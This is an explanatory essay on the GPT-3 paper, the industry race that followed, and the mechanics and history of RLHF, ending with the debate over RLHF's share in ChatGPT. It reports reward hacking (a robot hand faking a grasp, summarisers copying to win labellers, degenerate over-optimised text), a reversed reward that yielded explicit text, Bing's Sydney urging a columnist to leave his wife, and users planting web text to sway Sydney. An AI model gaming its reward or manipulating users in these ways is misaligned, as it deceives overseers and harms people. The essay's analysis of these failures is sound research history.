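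The LAMBADA benchmark tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, which requires following the whole paragraph. Progress had slowed to the point where doubling model size added only 1.5 percentage points, and some researchers had concluded that expanding hardware and data by further orders of magnitude was not the way forward. GPT-3 then scored 86.4%, against a previous best of 68.0%. Some of the passages had appeared in its training text, but it still scored 86.0% when the team excluded them. The episode matters for the later argument about whether scaling was inevitable, because competent researchers were publishing reasons to stop in early 2020.

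The team also asked about 80 Americans to tell short news articles written by GPT-3 from real ones. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. When the articles came from a deliberately bad model, readers were right 86% of the time. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 partly for fear of fake news, and the test showed that people could barely tell GPT-3's articles from real ones.

GPT-3 had many weaknesses. It scored 29.9% on Natural Questions, a harder set of factual questions, where a specially trained T5 reached 36.6%. It did poorly at comparing two sentences to see whether one followed from the other, and it could not reliably spell a word backwards. But few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did, so larger models knew more and were also better at learning from their prompts. This gave anyone who read the paper an obvious reason to build even larger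 models.

The GPT-3 paper's contribution statement makes the safety team's part clear: "Dario Amodei designed and led the research." Kaplan and McCandlish predicted that a giant model would keep improving, and used scaling laws to guide decisions about its size and data. Brown and Benjamin Mann, both later co-founders of Anthropic, are among the four researchers listed first as equal contributors. Jack Clark, another co-founder, led the analysis of ethical impacts. Big Technology's profile of Amodei reports that some people see him as the pioneer of the GPT-3 project, which is fair as long as it doesn't mean that the idea was his alone. The contribution statement credits Radford with first showing that language models can learn from examples in a prompt, and Sutskever with advocating the scaling of such models early on.

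### Rivals before and after ChatGPT

In June 2020 OpenAI opened an API, an interface through which customers' software could send text to GPT-3 and receive its output. Few-shot prompting made this a practical product because customers needed neither training data nor a machine learning team. Participants in a workshop on large language models found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from more parameters and data, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). Several expected further improvement from much larger models.

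Hao's account of the other companies separates the researchers, whom GPT-3 impressed, from the executives, most of whom waited for ChatGPT.

| Company | After GPT-3 (2020) | After ChatGPT (November 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Jeff Dean, the head of research, proposes pooling compute to train one giant model; the leadership declines | Leaders declare a "code red" and later merge Google Brain with DeepMind to build Gemini |
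| DeepMind | Gives more resources to large language models | Joins the merged laboratory |
| Meta (then Facebook) | Researchers ask for resources, are refused, and put together what compute they can | Mark Zuckerberg commits the company's full resources |
| Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu | Add large language models to their existing research | Chinese companies and investors fund far larger models |

DeepMind shifted the most after GPT-3, but OpenAI's safety researchers had also influenced it more directly. Irving joined DeepMind in October 2019, about seven months before the GPT-3 paper, and soon circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI, which argued that scaling up language models was worthwhile and that text alone might be enough to produce very general AI. When GPT-3 appeared, DeepMind therefore already employed someone who had predicted that this kind of model would work. This makes its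 decision to scale weak evidence of what a laboratory would have done without any contact with OpenAI's safety team.

Hao reports that the researchers at Meta also had to contend with Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, who thought pure scaling would soon reach its limits.

Other sources support some of this. Amodei told Patel that the excitement over ChatGPT had been a "starting gun" for Chinese developers, who were now trying hard to catch up. But in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, he had told the Future of Life Institute, speaking of models like GPT-3, that "it seems like everyone has one nowadays". Ganguli and colleagues described the same burst of models.

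Several companies built models of GPT-3's size within about two years, so the table does not show that the industry was inactive until ChatGPT. But they mostly did not reorganise themselves around these models or spend many times more on the next one. Those steps required evidence that large numbers of ordinary people would use such a system, which GPT-3 had not provided.

This limits how much of the later boom anyone can blame on the GPT-3 paper alone. But GPT-3 still affected how the boom unfolded. ChatGPT ran on a descendant of GPT-3, and by the time it appeared, Google and others had engineers who had already trained very large models, so they could probably respond much faster than if they had started from nothing. Counting only the money spent before November 2022 leaves out this part of GPT-3's effect.

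### What happened to the plan to wait

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper at the end of May 2020 and began selling access to the model in June. If the plan was to build quickly, hold the model back and use the time for safety, OpenAI held it back for only a few weeks after publishing the paper.

Hao reports that this was not what Amodei had wanted. Before he left, he and others discussed Altman's behaviour with individual board members. Amodei and the others believed Altman had already settled the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 while letting objectors think they had a say. The Amodeis gave the Future of Life Institute a gentler explanation for leaving, a shared commitment to scaling and safety together. That is compatible with Hao's version but does not confirm it, and founders of a young company had good reasons not to describe a quarrel in public.

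Even if Hao is right about Altman, OpenAI gave away its lead through the GPT-3 paper as well as the commercial release. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* lists the number of layers in each model, the batch sizes, the learning rates, and the sources and proportions of the training text. Competitors could not download GPT-3, but they could learn from the paper how OpenAI had made it and, more importantly, that the expense had been worth it. Amodei led the research and helped write the paper, and a plan that relied on staying ahead required him to publish less, whatever Altman decided about the API.

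OpenAI did get a lead of about a year, counting to the first burst of similar models, but it did not use that year to make GPT-3 safe before selling it. InstructGPT, the version trained with RLHF, came out in January 2022, some 19 months after the API opened. Until then, customers used models without that training, although RLHF had supposedly been the whole reason for building them. Practical precautions also seem to have come late. One of the founders remembers that a colleague, who had run trust and safety teams at the payments company Stripe, asked only after GPT-3 whether the others had heard of such teams. The story is a joke at their own expense, but it suggests that the company had not prepared for the release.

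Members of the same group got another chance to hold a model back in 2022, when the decision was theirs. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He thought the company had lost a good deal commercially by waiting. The delay is decent evidence that the group sincerely wanted to hold models back, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime and the race began anyway. The group had been ahead of its rivals in 2020, when it could not stop the release of GPT-3. By the time it controlled a release, it had little or no lead left to use, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-3.5 early in 2022.

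## How RLHF turns human judgments into a training signal

Some goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. Reinforcement learning normally needs a reward function, a formula that scores a system's behaviour, and the system learns to do whatever scores highly. OpenAI's safety team took two hours to write a reward function for getting a simulated robot to do backflips, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The function combined the speed of backward rotation with height and a few other quantities. The robot flipped, but less elegantly than one that had learned from a person choosing between two short video clips at a time.

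Christiano, Leike and colleagues were worried about badly specified goals in more powerful AI systems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) gives the examples of scrambling an egg and cleaning a table, since it isn't clear how to express either task in terms of a robot's sensor readings. Demonstrating the task doesn't always help, because people can't easily show a machine how to move a body very different from their own. The researchers wanted a method that would work whenever people could recognise the right behaviour.

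A system may need thousands of hours of practice, and nobody can watch all of it. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought that training on human evaluations was impractical for mundane reasons like this, so they took little interest in the harder problems he cared about, such as what happens when a system learns to mislead its evaluators. RLHF reduces the human time needed by having people judge a small sample of outputs and training a reward model to score the rest. Christiano saw it as a first step because it could remove the mundane objection, and because the more ambitious methods he had in mind would also have to learn from a limited number of human judgments.

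### From a choice to a score

Suppose a developer wants a language model to write good summaries. The model writes two summaries of the same text, and a person picks the better one without scoring either. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had tried asking for scores from 1 to 10, but even careful labellers used the scale differently, many scores bunched at 7 and 8, and labellers' standards drifted as the model's outputs changed. Comparing two summaries avoids most of these problems.

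The reward model reads the text and one summary and outputs a single number, r. Developers usually make it from a copy of the language model, replacing the last layer so that it produces a score instead of the next token. If the two summaries score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is:

P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring option is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22), or 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so 5.2 and 4.2 would give the same answer. This formula is the Bradley–Terry model from statistics. Chess ratings work in much the same way, and a reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

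The scores are meaningless at first. The developer trains the reward model to lower its loss, calculated as in pretraining but for the person's choice instead of the next token:

loss = −log P(chosen summary)

In this example, the reward model gives the first summary a 0.73 probability of being chosen. If the person chooses it, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, and training widens the gap between the two scores. If the person chooses the second summary, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training narrows the gap. The change is proportional to the probability the model gave the rejected summary, so the surprising choice changes the scores almost three times as much as the expected one (0.73 versus 0.27).

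Disagreement between people lets the reward model learn how strong a preference is, even though each labeller only said which summary was better. If 73 out of 100 people prefer the first summary, the loss is lowest when the reward gap is about 1. A gap of 3 would predict 95% agreement, and the loss would be higher because 27 people chose the other summary.

### Staying close to the starting point

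Next, the developer trains the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes the tokens in better-than-expected summaries more probable and those in worse ones less probable. Ziegler and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization, which limits how much the model can change in one update. Schulman and colleagues had published this algorithm in 2017, so an important component of RLHF for language models came from OpenAI's general reinforcement learning research, not from the safety team.

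The reward model is reliable only for text similar to what people have compared. A language model in training will eventually find strange text that scores highly for no good reason. Ziegler and colleagues showed this by training a model to maximise an automatic measure of positive sentiment with nothing to hold it back. It continued a passage about a woman's love with phrases like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". To prevent this, developers subtract a penalty from the score:

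R = r − β × log(π / ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole output, ρ is the probability that the starting model assigned to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over many outputs, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Suppose the output that scored 1.2 is 24 tokens long, β is 0.1, and training has made each token 1.5 times as likely as before. The whole output is then 1.5²⁴, or about 17,000, times as likely. The natural logarithm of that is 9.7, so the penalty is 0.97 and the reward drops from 1.2 to 0.23. An output that scored 0.2 and is no more likely than before incurs no penalty, so its reward stays at 0.2. The better output has lost nearly all of its advantage, so there is little reason to make it even more likely.

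The best possible model under the penalty gives each output a probability proportional to ρ × exp(r/β). Scoring 1 point higher than another output therefore multiplies an output's relative odds by exp(10), or about 22,000, when β is 0.1, but only by 2.7 when β is 1. The smaller β is, the more the reward model can change the language model's behavior. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts.

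### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The first experiments, in 2017, had no such penalty. Instead, people kept comparing new clips as the system learned, so that the reward model could keep up with its behaviour. Christiano had considered testing the method only with simulated judgments, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that judgments from real people would be more convincing.

Contractors read a description of one or two sentences and then compared clips lasting one or two seconds. Each comparison took 3 to 5 seconds. The reward model added up its predicted reward over each clip and used the totals as r₁ and r₂. It also allowed for a 10% chance that the contractor had answered at random, since people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

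| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most; better than the standard method on the driving game Enduro |
| Backflips | 900 | The robot flips, lands upright and repeats |
| Moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned with under an hour of feedback |
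| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Stays almost exactly level for much of the game |

The last three tasks are the most relevant to the safety problem, because the researchers had no reward function for them. Teaching the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated practice. But the researchers gave the feedback for these three tasks themselves, so only the other experiments tested whether non-experts could provide it. Each result with human feedback also came from a single run, so small differences between methods are unreliable.

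The method kept costs as low as Christiano needed. Training on an Atari game cost about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the American minimum wage. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reports that a person had to review around 0.1% of the behaviour.

The method also failed on some tasks. The system never got past the first level of Qbert with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Pong, when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. The system sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping it. Once someone noticed the trick, OpenAI fixed the problem by adding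 thick lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

Several groups had already trained systems on human comparisons or ratings, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their basic approach followed earlier work. Some of that work had used robots with four degrees of freedom and hand-designed features. The 2017 team worked on tasks with dozens of degrees of freedom and trained systems to play Atari games from the pixels. Their contribution was to make the idea work with modern neural networks using a practical amount of human feedback.

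### The summariser that learned to copy

In mid-2017 Radford helped Christiano try the method on language models. They used LSTMs, a type of network older than the Transformer, and the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano then hoped to finish a better version in the first half of 2018, but the results did not appear until September 2019. By then Irving's team had GPT-2 to work with. The failed prototype gives some support to Amodei's view that language models had to improve before RLHF could be useful.

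Ziegler and colleagues first trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from novels in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Labellers chose the best of four continuations at a time, so that they had to read the opening text only once per set. After 5,000 of these choices, labellers preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. For cheerfulness, they also preferred it 77% of the time to a model trained on an automatic sentiment score the team had derived from Amazon reviews, which suggests that human judgments specified "cheerful" better than the score did.

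Summarising was harder. The team collected 60,000 choices for each of two kinds of text, with these results:

| Result for the model trained on feedback | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Copies whole sentences from the source | 71% of the time | 98% of the time |
| Labellers prefer it to the human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| Labellers prefer it to the first three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |
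| Accurate summaries, out of 30 checked by the researchers | 26 | 29 |

In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a model trained to summarize text learned to copy sentences from it. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones people had written, and liked the output of a trivial program that just copied the opening even more. The researchers, however, thought the human-written summaries conveyed the overall message better. They explained that labellers wanted to work quickly and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". The instructions told labellers to reject inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying. A copied sentence is nearly always accurate, so it takes less time to check than a paraphrase.

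This failure was more subtle than the robot hand, because the reward model had correctly learned what the labellers rewarded, but that differed from what the researchers wanted. The results were also encouraging in one way, because the model that copied was mostly accurate, though its summaries were dull. A model trained only to imitate human-written summaries was accurate on 8 of 30 Reddit posts and 19 of 30 news articles, and it often swapped names or combined facts wrongly.

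Part of the problem was that the team needed each judgment back about half an hour after the model wrote the text, so they often discovered that a labeller was careless only after using that person's answers. When choosing the best of four outputs, researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with labellers only around 40% of the time. Agreement by chance would be 25%.

### A small model beats a large one

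Under Christiano, the team spent the next year fixing this. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected judgments in large batches instead of continuously. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, they hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, which removed the incentive to hurry. Researchers answered questions in a shared chat room and held video calls with individual contractors. Contractors and researchers came to agree on which of two summaries was better 77% of the time, slightly above the 73% agreement among the researchers.

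The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and trained GPT-3-style models. They measured quality by how often people preferred a model's summary to the one the poster had written. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback won 61% of the time, while a model about ten times as large, trained only to imitate the human-written summaries, won 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback won about 70%.

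The gap exists partly because imitation penalises a model for choosing an unexpected synonym in much the same way as for inventing a fact, and teaches it to reproduce bad examples as well as good ones. A comparison shows which of the model's own outputs is better and which to avoid.

Some of the improvement came from length, because labellers preferred longer summaries and the models learned to write them. After the team corrected for this, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's 70% fell to 65%. In *on learning to summarize*, nostalgebraist (2020), a blogger who had worked with similar models, raised the more basic objection that the same contractors seemed to have both trained and judged the models, and it's hardly surprising that people prefer a model trained on their own preferences. The contractors' high agreement with the researchers partly answers this, since it suggests that the contractors'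 tastes weren't peculiar to them. The models also wrote good summaries of news articles, although none of the feedback concerned news.

Stiennon and colleagues also acknowledged that they had not tested a model trained to imitate high-quality example summaries collected for the same money. The 61% and 43% therefore compare RLHF using carefully collected judgments with imitation of summaries Reddit users happened to write. They show that the full method worked very well, but not how much of the gain required reinforcement learning.

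The experiment also showed why the penalty matters. As the team weakened it, summaries at first improved, then got worse, and eventually the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that people disliked. For a post by a 28-year-old asking whether it was too late to take up gymnastics, the over-trained model wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a rude demand to change the policy. Still, the reward model was a better guide than ROUGE, the usual automatic measure, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. Once the models had learned from feedback, ROUGE matched labellers' choices between two summaries only about 50% of the time, compared with 62% for the reward model.

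Scale helped, but the research on summarising did not need a model as large as the full GPT-3. Doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1. The model that won 61% of its comparisons had less than 1% as many parameters as the full GPT-3.

The reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, and nostalgebraist wondered why developers couldn't train on the preferences directly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) later showed how. At the balance point described above, the gap between two outputs' scores depends only on how far the language model's probabilities have moved. A developer can therefore put those probabilities into the preference formula and fit the language model to people's choices without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.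 In tests on summarising and simple dialogue, this method matched or beat the older procedure.

### Better at whatever people can judge

The researchers stated their safety motive in all three papers, unlike in the scaling laws paper, and also described how the work could be useful. Christiano and colleagues began by arguing that a way to handle hard-to-specify goals could "increase the reach of machine learning more broadly". Ziegler and colleagues called the work important "both from a capability and safety perspective". In 2020 OpenAI pointed out that training a small model on feedback was more cost-effective for a specific task than building a bigger one.

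The safety and commercial benefits of RLHF are hard to separate. Safety researchers see an invented fact in a summary as a sign that the model is pursuing the wrong objective, but it also makes the product worse for customers. RLHF makes such mistakes rarer when people can spot them, which helps both groups. Stiennon and colleagues expected the method to work on any task where people can compare outputs, including dialogue, translation, question answering, speech and music.

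The procedure also works for bad goals. As nostalgebraist noted, the reinforcement learning half will maximise any score, whether or not it reflects human preferences. Ziegler and colleagues discovered this by accident when a programming error reversed the reward while the penalty kept the text fluent. They had told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished. Stiennon and colleagues warned that someone could deliberately train a model to pursue harmful goals, such as manipulating people's beliefs or making them dependent on it.

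The method stops helping where human judgment fails, as the copied summaries and the robot hand showed. The safety team's long-term interest was in tasks beyond that limit. Ziegler and colleagues saw the work as a step towards methods such as debate, and Stiennon and colleagues were particularly interested in tasks where people can't easily evaluate the output. Commercial developers had plenty to gain within the limit, because customers want help with many tasks whose results they can judge themselves. RLHF could therefore improve products immediately, but much of the safety benefit the researchers hoped for depended on further research that might not succeed.

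RLHF has since become a standard part of training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one of three main methods that developers apply after pretraining. The others are supervised fine-tuning and a newer form of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. RLHF remains the main approach for qualities like tone and helpfulness, which people recognise but no program can verify. Soon after the summarising experiments, some of Christiano's team at OpenAI started applying RLHF to the models that customers were using, which led to InstructGPT.

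## How much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF?

Ten months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI began offering customers models that follow instructions. Its alignment team, which had taken over Christiano's work on RLHF, developed these models and published detailed comparisons of them with and without RLHF. OpenAI never published such comparisons for ChatGPT, so the earlier models are the best evidence of what RLHF added.

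### Training GPT-3 to follow instructions

GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, which made it awkward to use. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments, whereas InstructGPT wrote the story.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they made InstructGPT from GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors. Training had three stages:

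| Stage | What the contractors did | Prompts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Wrote example answers | About 13,000 | A model that imitates the answers |
| Reward modelling | Ranked between 4 and 9 outputs for each prompt | 33,000 | A 6-billion-parameter model that scores outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing more | 31,000 | InstructGPT |

Ranking is an efficient use of a contractor's time, since ranking nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website, so the training covered tasks that people wanted done. The choice of tasks seems to have mattered a lot. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of standard language tasks with written instructions, using about a million examples from each. Contractors still preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN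 model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Question answering and classification, which are common in public collections because they are easy to mark, made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

The best-known result is that contractors preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. GPT-3 did better with a carefully chosen prompt with examples, but the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

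None of these figures isolates the effect of RLHF, because InstructGPT had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. A closer comparison is with the 175-billion-parameter model that had only supervised fine-tuning, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to that model 73% of the time. A separate group of contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, so the result was not just due to InstructGPT being trained to its judges' tastes. But the supervised model had learned from 13,000 prompts, while InstructGPT also had rankings on another set of 33,000. Ouyang and colleagues did not test what would have happened if the contractors had spent the extra time writing more example answers. The 73% therefore reflects both reinforcement learning and a good deal of additional human work.

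RLHF used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the RLHF run took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Yet RLHF did more for customers than making the model 100 times larger. The team concluded that, for the time being, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training bigger ones, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought. They meant this as good news for safety, because companies will adopt a cheap technique. A manager with purely commercial aims could have reached the same conclusion.

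The gains in safety were more uneven. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's when told to be toxic. The team thought the model's greatest limitation was that it usually did what users asked, even if the result could cause harm. Training had put helpfulness first, and the contractors had not taught the model to refuse.

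### More capable, or easier to use?

A model can please people more without gaining new abilities. GPT-3 could generally answer questions about computer code, but it needed more careful prompting than InstructGPT did. Even without a specially written prompt, it answered one of the researchers' questions about a piece of code around half the time. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, a loss the researchers called an alignment tax. They removed most of it by mixing some ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning, but InstructGPT still lagged behind GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

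Anthropic studied the same question across a range of model sizes in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Workers talked with a model and chose the better of two replies at each turn. For the harmlessness data, they instead tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The team included Amodei, Kaplan, Brown and several others who had worked on GPT-3.

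Small models got much worse at standard tests after RLHF. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters got better when the prompt contained only an instruction, and did about the same as before when it also contained examples. This is roughly what one would expect if RLHF mostly made existing abilities easier to reach, because examples in the prompt already do this to some extent. The programming results fit this explanation too. RLHF improved the scores of large models fine-tuned on code, even though the feedback contained hardly any code. But giving the original model a suitable prompt worked slightly better.

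The difference between small and large models may be partly due to the experiment's design. Bai and colleagues collected their feedback using 52-billion-parameter models, so the conversations suited large models better than small ones. They also did not compare RLHF with supervised training on a matching set of example conversations. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) came closer to that comparison in an earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They found that training on ranked preferences worked much better than imitation and often improved faster with model size. But they were testing how well models could tell good outputs from bad ones, which is what a reward model does, and a better reward model doesn't guarantee a much better assistant.

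OpenAI later reported a cleaner comparison in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. Averaged over a set of exams, GPT-4 scored 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. On questions with a fixed format, RLHF made almost no difference to what the model knew or could work out.

RLHF did little to extend what the best models could do for an expert who knew how to prompt them. It made those abilities available to people who would never have learned to write such prompts, and who are a much larger market. The charge against the safety researchers is therefore more that they helped attract investment to AI than that they advanced its capabilities.

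### Thirty months between GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. He argued that the method was not yet very important commercially, because imitation worked nearly as well and developers had other ways to fix obvious problems. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many people discuss AI risk, found this baffling. He thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so deserved most of the credit for a product that had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He added that the two releases were only a year and a half apart, and guessed that OpenAI had made no major changes to the underlying model in that time.

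The dates are wrong. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020 and ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 30 months later. OpenAI also changed the model a good deal:

| Date | Model | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | Pretraining on text |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT | Training to follow instructions |
| Early 2022 | GPT-3.5 | A new base model |
| 2022 | text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 with supervised fine-tuning |
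| Late November 2022 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 with RLHF |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 with RLHF and training on dialogue, in a free chat interface |

OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on text and code written before the last quarter of 2021, according to AIwire (2022). Schulman's team soon noticed that it was good at helping with programming. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, an exam-style test, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists GPT-3.5 at 70.0%. OpenAI didn't say how much of that gain came from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning, but GPT-4's exam results suggest that RLHF would account for little of it. Habryka's premise that almost nothing besides RLHF had changed is therefore false.

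His conclusion could still be right, since the better base model had been on sale for months without causing a sensation. Christiano offered other explanations for that. Earlier models were meant for software developers, while OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users and made it very easy to try. Most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was, so when ChatGPT spread they saw more than two years of progress at once. Christiano thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had used only supervised training on good dialogues.

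They disagreed mainly about this last claim. Habryka replied that RLHF is more flexible, because writing good example answers is laborious and gives a developer less control over details, such as keeping a chatbot away from controversial statements. He thought these statements had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought the biggest problem was that the underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5. He also said that example answers let a developer specify behaviour very precisely, although he accepted that supervised fine-tuning gave worse results.

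The results for InstructGPT support Habryka's point about control less than one might expect. In the team's test of toxic language, the model with supervised fine-tuning alone was the least toxic. Contractors liked its outputs least, though, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was writing very short or degenerate responses, which would also have kept a chatbot from succeeding.

### The same model with and without RLHF

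The closest thing to a direct test of RLHF's effect is comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003. Both were GPT-3.5 models, but OpenAI trained only text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement.

OpenAI warned, however, that two models trained by the same method might have learned from different data, so some of the improvement could have come from newer or better data. The tests may also have missed what mattered most. A typical benchmark measures average quality on ordinary requests, while a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about the worst thing it will do when thousands of people are trying to provoke it. Two models with similar benchmark scores could differ greatly in their worst behavior.

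Calling text-davinci-002 the model without human feedback is also misleading. OpenAI trained it to imitate answers written by people and outputs from its own models that contractors had rated seven out of seven. It therefore learned from human ratings, but without a reward model or reinforcement learning, so it counts as RLHF only if the term is used broadly. The comparison provides some evidence about the value of reinforcement learning, but very little about what OpenAI could have built without paying people to judge outputs.

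After ChatGPT's release, Meta researchers tested the case for imitation more directly. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 mainly from online forums and wrote the other 250 themselves. On 300 test prompts, people judged the model's answer at least as good as text-davinci-003's 65% of the time, and at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. The researchers concluded that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that a small amount of further training is enough to teach it the style of an assistant.

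This is decent evidence for Christiano's view, but the two models differed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. LIMA's base model, LLaMA, was a newer design trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which could have made up for a weaker method of fine-tuning. The examples also reflected some human judgment, since the researchers used forum votes to help find good answers. They also acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial products. An unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could easily produce a poor answer, which matters more to a company with millions of users than to a research team with 300 prompts. And by 2023 people knew what a good chatbot sounded like, which made it easier to write 250 examples.

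### Sydney

Habryka thought that the chat version of Microsoft's Bing search engine, which was much worse than ChatGPT, had settled the argument in his favour. Microsoft opened it to testers in February 2023, and they discovered that its internal name was Sydney. In long conversations its replies became hostile or emotional. It told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft soon limited each conversation to five turns.

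Some outsiders guessed that Microsoft had fine-tuned Sydney on chat transcripts without using RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Sydney was an example of what the next-best method produced, and a company could not profitably sell it. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix Sydney.

The argument rests on a guess about how Sydney was trained, which nobody outside the companies knew. Even if the guess was right, Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways. According to OpenAI, Bing ran on a next-generation model that Microsoft had customised for search (Heaven, 2023, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*). Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that this was GPT-4. Sydney could also read web pages during a conversation, including articles about its own bad behaviour, and some users deliberately put text online to influence it. ChatGPT had no web access at the time.

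Sydney's faults aren't clear evidence of a lack of RLHF, either. It often repeated itself, more than text-davinci-002 or Google's chatbot LaMDA did. Neither of those had gone through reinforcement learning, so poor fine-tuning of some other kind could be to blame. Schulman also told Patel that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. It first fine-tuned the model with the methods it had developed for its instruction-following models, which he called the company's flagship reinforcement learning effort. The resulting models were sometimes amazing, he said, but they also hallucinated a lot and were occasionally "pretty unhinged". Sydney might therefore have behaved much as it did even if Microsoft had used those methods.

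Sydney shows that a powerful base model and a free chat interface were not enough to make a well-behaved product. Something in ChatGPT's fine-tuning worked much better, and the candidates include RLHF, careful data collection, and months of testing.

### What the people who built ChatGPT thought

ChatGPT went through the same three training stages as InstructGPT. According to OpenAI (2022), trainers first wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from their conversations with the chatbot, and OpenAI repeated the process several times. ChatGPT was often wordy because the trainers preferred long answers that looked thorough.

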